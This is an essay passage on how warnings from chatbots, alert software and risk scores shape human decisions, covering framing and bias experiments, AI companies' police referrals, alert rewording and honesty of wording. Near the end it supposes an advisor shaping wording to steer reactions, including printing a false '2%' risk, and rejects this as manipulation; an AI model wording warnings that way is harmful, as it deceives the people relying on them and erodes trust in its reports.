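A hospital can record what its staff do after an alert, but a company that runs a chatbot usually can't see what users do after a warning. If a user asks whether a neighbour is dangerous and gets a warning, the company doesn't find out whether the user then locked the door, called the police or went next door armed. If the user later reports a fight, the warning will look correct even if the user started it.

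A chatbot's wording also varies. Every nurse who gets a hospital alert sees the same message, so researchers can test it in a trial. A chatbot may describe the same risk as "worth keeping an eye on" to one user and as "a serious warning sign" to another, and researchers can learn little about one phrase from a trial of the other.

Users can ask follow-up questions, which should often help. An officer who could ask where a report of a gun came from might learn that the caller thought the gun was a toy. But the way people ask can also change the answer. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models questions about health, money, careers and legal rights. They stated the same probability sometimes as a gain and sometimes as a loss, for example as a 90% chance of success or a 10% chance of failure. This changed the category of the models'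 recommendation in 32.4% of comparisons, though seldom to the direct opposite. Putting the probabilities into a standard format made the advice much more consistent. A frightened user might similarly get more alarming advice because of how they phrase a question, though the study didn't test questions about violent neighbours.

Finally, a popular chatbot repeats the same phrasing across a huge number of conversations. If an alarming phrase leads one user in 10,000 to do something dangerous, a million conversations will produce about 100 such cases. They will be scattered across many towns, so probably nobody will connect them.

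### Describing a risk or recommending an action

The first experiments on this question used much older AI. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. For each call, they chose whether to send medical help or call the police, and they were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and whether the summary described him as Muslim.

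Some participants also saw advice from a language model. The researchers had biased one version of the model with only 2,000 short example sentences, so that it suggested calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). The table shows how much each kind of advice multiplied the odds that participants would call the police.

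| Participants and model | Recommendation to call the police | Flag for risk of violence |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, unbiased model | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Clinicians, biased model | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts, unbiased model | 2.87 | 1.18 |
| Non-experts, biased model | 3.82 | 0.99 |

If participants would otherwise call the police in 30% of cases, multiplying the odds by 2.8 raises that to about 55%. Without advice, participants treated the groups of men alike. When the biased model gave recommendations, participants' odds of calling the police were about 1.5 to 1.7 times as high for African-American or Muslim men, but when it gave flags instead, the groups did not clearly differ. Clinical training did little to protect participants from the influence of the biased recommendations.

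The comparison slightly favours the flags because the two formats also differed in when they gave advice. When the model found no risk of violence, participants in the recommendation groups saw advice to send medical help, while those in the flag groups saw no flag. The recommendations therefore pushed participants' decisions in both directions, and the flags in only one.

A description can also be dangerous without recommending anything. The dispatcher in Taylor's simulator said only that a man appeared to be holding a gun, which more than doubled mistaken shootings. Perhaps flags let people use their own judgement mainly when they have time to, as Adam and colleagues' participants did at their computers.

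A risk score alone can also change decisions. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports an online experiment with 2,140 members of the public. Some decided whether to jail defendants before trial, and others decided whether to approve government loans for home repairs. Half of all participants saw a risk score with no recommendation.

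The researchers wanted to know whether the score changed only how risky people thought a case was, or also how much risk they would accept. They couldn't ask the decision-makers for risk estimates, because asking would have made them think more about risk. Instead, they asked other participants to estimate the risk of the same cases, with or without the score, and used the averages.

The score changed how much risk people would accept. In the loan task, participants who saw it became more cautious at every level of perceived risk, which cut lending by an estimated 8.3% compared with what would have happened if the score had only improved their risk estimates. In the jail task, they reacted more strongly to increases in risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by an estimated 1.9%. The participants were laypeople making hypothetical decisions, so these percentages may not apply to judges.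 But the experiment is a reason to doubt that an advisor can give people a risk estimate without also changing how they weigh risk.

Judges respond to recommendations. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges already received risk scores. In June 2011 the state kept the scores but added a recommendation not to require money bail from defendants with low or moderate scores. High-risk defendants, who got no such recommendation, served as a comparison group. Judges then waived money bail for the lower-risk defendants 10 to 15 percentage points more often, a rise of about 50%.

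Albright's explanation is that if a released defendant committed a violent crime, the judge could share the blame with the legislature that had recommended release. But Black defendants benefited less from the recommendation than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants followed it less often.

### Deferring to advice that nobody can check

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulations of drone warfare that tested how people respond when an AI disagrees with them. Participants watched eight images flash past, each marked as an enemy or a civilian, and then had to remember how one of them had been marked. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. They didn't know that the robot's opinions were random.

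When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer in 58% of cases in the first experiment (135 people) and 67% in the second (423 people), even though the robot's introduction included a warning that it could be wrong. Accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second. Participants changed their answers almost as often when the robot's opinion appeared in a text box (65%) as when an animated humanoid spoke it (68%), so the effect doesn't depend on a human appearance.

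Changing an answer may have been reasonable, because participants were only about 55% confident at first and never learned which answers were correct. The experiments are evidence that a general disclaimer does little when people are unsure and can't check the advice.

People are more sceptical of moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of military decisions, participants often doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong, and none said they followed its advice blindly. But people's explanations are weak evidence of what influenced them, since none of Taylor's officers mentioned the dispatcher.

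Newer language models give much better advice than Holbrook's random robot. For *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered questions from the American medical licensing exam, read an analysis by one of eight models and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. With GPT-5.1, participants corrected a wrong answer in 25.6% of trials and abandoned a right one in 2.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 20% and zero.

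In 19 of the harmful changes, participants dropped a correct answer after reading an analysis that reached the same answer. One participant had correctly judged that a patient with earwax was hearing well, but switched after reading that the wax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss. The warning was accurate and cautious, but it drew attention to a danger that didn't matter for the decision.

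Cheng and colleagues attribute such changes partly to the models' wording. That is plausible, but the human experiment can't establish it because it didn't compare different wordings of the same information. Some participants might also have changed their answers just because they had a second chance.

### Emergency calls and frightened neighbours

Software that takes or summarises emergency calls influences what the police expect before they arrive. Adam's participants based their decisions on such summaries. In the calls about Henry Louis Gates and Tamir Rice, people dropped the callers' doubts before the message reached the officers. Software could preserve those doubts more reliably than a hurried call-taker, but it could also remove them from every call if its developers had trained it to be brief or to pick out signs of danger.

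A chatbot can affect the message even earlier. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his neighbour has been shouting at night and carrying something long and dark, and it replies that the neighbour may be armed. The man then reports an armed neighbour to the police. The call-taker can't tell that the gun was the chatbot's guess, and the dispatcher passes the report on to the officers. If the man asks the chatbot again after the police cars arrive, their presence may seem to confirm the guess.

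The chatbot could instead repeat what the man saw, say that it can't tell what the object was, and suggest that he describe it to the police without guessing. This has almost no downside if the neighbour really has a gun, because the police would still hear about the long, dark object and could ask about it.

### When an AI company calls the police

The company behind a chatbot can also send a warning about the user. At OpenAI, software flags conversations and trained staff read them in context, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people, even if the user hasn't named a target, a method or a time.

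OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026 and said they helped disrupt violent plots. But Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company didn't publish how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. If the police visit a user and no attack follows, they may have prevented one, or the user may never have planned one. OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027. The most useful information to include would be what the police found after each referral and whether they used force.

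Mistaken referrals are hard to avoid because real plots are so rare. In an invented example, 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack. The company refers 80 of them to the police, along with one in 100,000 of its other users. The police receive about 1,080 names, of which about 1,000 are mistakes. OpenAI's total suggests that it refers far fewer people, but we can't tell what share of them are dangerous without knowing how the referrals turned out.

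One referral concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. According to Rijo, OpenAI alerted the FBI, the FBI passed the information to Brazil, and the authorities there held him for 54 days. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, they couldn't see whether he was answering a question, continuing a story or ignoring attempts to calm him down.

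*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises press reports about two users whom Anthropic referred to law enforcement. On a Friday in August, a user wrote that he had bought a rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic contacted the police the following Tuesday. He later said he had been joking, and the police had not arrested him by early September. Six weeks after his messages, a Florida woman told Claude that she would shoot up a sheriff's office, and later that she had a new gun. Deputies arrested her at home, and she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

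Anthropic could reasonably have reported both threats. But Brinsa objects that the company hasn't said publicly what threshold it uses, who applies it or how fast they must act. Speed may also be a problem elsewhere. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who can't keep up with disturbing messages.

Referrals could also make people stop talking about their problems, as child-protection critics fear. Someone who writes down violent thoughts to get rid of them may stop if the police might read what they write. That could remove a chance to calm the person down, though there is no direct evidence yet that it happens.

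### Rewriting a weapon alert

Suppose a school camera flags a student outside the gym, and officers hear this:

> Suspicious person with a weapon outside the gym.

A better version might be:

> At 7:04 p.m. a camera outside the gym showed a student holding a dark object, which software classed as a possible gun. Nobody has confirmed this or reported shots or threats. The main danger is that you rush an unarmed student or stand in the open near an armed one. Staying behind cover and keeping your distance while you look at his hands reduces both risks. School safety staff are checking the image and will send the result on this channel.

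The new alert gives the observation and its source before the inference, so officers know what to look for and can judge a camera image differently from a witness's report of a gun. The Gates and Rice calls show how much information officers can lose when they hear only the conclusion, and Adam's experiment supports describing a risk without telling people what to conclude. But no study described here has tested the order of the sentences. Taylor's dispatcher used the cautious phrase "appears to be", and officers still made mistakes. Adding a likely innocent explanation might work better, since Taylor's true report of a phone nearly eliminated the mistakes, but Taylor didn't test a message that mentioned both possibilities.

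The alert also describes the danger under each response. Boeken and colleagues proved that such conditional forecasts can be correct when no single forecast can, but their mathematical proof is not evidence that officers would use them well. A police department would rarely know the actual probabilities, so describing the two dangers in words is safer than inventing percentages, which officers might trust too much.

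The evidence best supports warnings that recommend an action. Albright's study shows that a recommendation can change experienced officials' decisions even when the risk score stays the same. The Stanford Hospital alert, which called for a checklist, seems to have reduced emergencies, while the kidney pop-up, which didn't recommend any treatment, had no overall benefit.

The recommended action could still be wrong, and Adam's participants followed biased recommendations as readily as unbiased ones. The alert should therefore leave open whether the student is armed and give only instructions that should make the approach safer in either case. Senior officers and trainers should choose those instructions in advance rather than have software generate them during an emergency. They could try both versions of the alert in a simulator, with armed and unarmed suspects, and measure mistaken shootings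 and how quickly officers react to a real gun.

Any cancellation should be sent through the same channels as the alert. The officers at Kenwood High School never heard that reviewers had cancelled the alert, whereas in Florida the correction reached an officer in time. This recommendation is inferred from only these two cases, but it seems hard to dispute. The system could keep a list of everyone who received the alert and ask each person to confirm that they received the cancellation. People also forward alerts by phone, so each alert should say when it was sent and tell readers to check whether it is still active before they pass it on.

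A warning is harder for a chatbot to withdraw than for a monitored system, because the user may already have left. The chatbot could show a correction when the user returns, but that won't reach the neighbour or the police. This is a reason for a chatbot to be more careful about guesses it can't take back.

Finally, the best person to warn is someone who can reduce the danger and is unlikely to add to it. The Kenwood principal was supposed to receive alerts only for information, but could still set off a police response. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* describes an OpenAI policy of directing suicidal users to helplines without automatically involving the police. OpenAI also notifies parents in rare cases when a teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress, and in April 2026 it planned to let adults name a trusted contact.

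These options avoid sending armed officers to someone who needs support. But a parent may be the cause of the teenager's distress, and an adult may have come to fear their trusted contact. OpenAI gives parents only the information they need to keep the teenager safe, not the conversation. This protects privacy, but parents may have little idea what the warning is based on. Choosing whom to alert is mostly a matter of judgement, because neither OpenAI's policies nor the reported cases show which recipient does the most good.

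### When a blunt warning may be better

Softer warnings can fail when the danger is real. In Adam's experiment, flags protected people from a biased model but also made an unbiased one less useful. If non-experts would otherwise have called the police in 30% of cases, an unbiased recommendation would have raised this to about 55%, and an unbiased flag to only 34%. A non-expert who ignores a flag for violence may send an unprotected medical crew to a dangerous man.

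Not sending a warning can be worse than sending one. OpenAI's software flagged an account whose owner later carried out a deadly attack in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to a Canadian minister that staff had banned the account in June 2025 but found no credible and imminent plan that met the threshold for telling the police. Under its newer criteria, OpenAI would refer the account to the police. The ban also didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT, as the company later found that the attacker had a second account.

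We can't know whether a referral would have prevented the attack, since the police might have found no grounds for an arrest. But the case shows why a company might accept more false alarms, and why it would be unfair to count only the harm that warnings cause.

A simple calculation can help to compare the two kinds of harm. Let *p* be the share of warnings that are true, *b* the harm that a warning prevents when it is true, and *h* the harm it causes when it is false. If a true warning does no harm of its own, warning people does more good than harm when:

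p × b > (1 − p) × h

If one warning in 100 is true, each true warning must prevent more than 99 times as much harm as each false one causes. A school gun alert might meet this condition, because a gunman can kill many people and most false alerts end without an injury, but a chatbot's guess that a noisy neighbour is armed probably wouldn't. The rewritten alert is meant to reduce *h* without reducing *b*, and a simulator trial with only unarmed suspects couldn't show whether it had succeeded.

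The right length for an alert also depends on how much time officers have. The rewritten alert has about 80 words, while the original has eight. The longer version suits an uncertain observation that officers have several minutes to consider on the way. An alert that someone is firing in the gym should begin with the shooting and leave out most of the explanation.

### Honesty about the effect of a warning

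An advisor that can predict how people will react could choose its words to produce the reaction it prefers. This may save lives, but it can also turn a warning into manipulation. The advisor can't avoid all influence, since it has to present even an accurate percentage as either a chance of harm or a chance of safety.

Cheng and colleagues propose a framework that offers one standard for judging a warning's influence. It compares two people with the same information and goals, one who draws the right conclusions from the evidence and one who reacts to the wording as people really do. The difference between how well their decisions turn out on average measures how much the wording hurts decisions. For example, if perfectly reasoned decisions would turn out well in 90 of 100 cases, and decisions turn out well in 80 cases for readers of one warning and 87 for readers of another, the second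 warning is better. By this standard, good wording helps readers act on the evidence in pursuit of their own goals, whatever the advisor would like them to do.

The standard measures only how a decision turns out for the person who makes it, so it needs to change for warnings about other people. An officer who acts on a warning and shoots a man holding a phone may go home unhurt, but the standard also has to include the death of the man, who never read the warning.

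The standard also doesn't rule out lying. Suppose one alert in ten is true, but officers who read "10%" react in a way that would suit a 40% risk. The designers could get a more suitable reaction by printing "2%". This might reduce mistaken shootings for a while, but an officer who relied on the number could step into the open in front of a gunman. Once officers noticed that one alert in ten was real, they would also have good reason to distrust everything else on the screen.

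A truthful alert could print 10%, add that nine of the last ten objects were harmless, and recommend staying behind cover. The designers would still be trying to influence the officers, but the alert would still work if they explained exactly how and why. That seems a good test of honesty. Printing 2% would fail it, and so would leaving out the possible gun to keep officers calm.

The alert could even include a warning about its own likely effect, such as a reminder to officers that a report of a gun makes other objects look like guns. The reminder is true and relevant, but it may not help much, because people can't easily correct for an influence they don't notice.

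It also matters who decides whether advice encourages caution or leniency. Kentucky's legislature recommended leniency openly, and voters could object. In Green and Chen's experiment, the scores made people more cautious, though no one had chosen that result. A company that adjusts a chatbot's tone could have a similar effect on many more decisions, so it should publish how it wants the chatbot to warn people and the results of its wording tests.

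The honesty problem is hardest when the user is afraid and the advisor knows very little. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her partner is going to hurt her. The chatbot has only her account, and it can't know whether she will leave that night, confront him or stay. Any confident prediction would be a guess, and its accuracy might depend on what she does after reading it.

The chatbot can still point out which details she described are worrying, what remains uncertain, and how the danger might change if she confronts him, leaves or waits. It can suggest steps that make sense whether or not he is violent, such as contacting a domestic violence service from a device he can't check, and calling the police if she is in immediate danger. It shouldn't exaggerate to make her leave, but it also shouldn't play down what she has described to prevent a confrontation, because if he is dangerous,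 her fear may get her out of the house in time.
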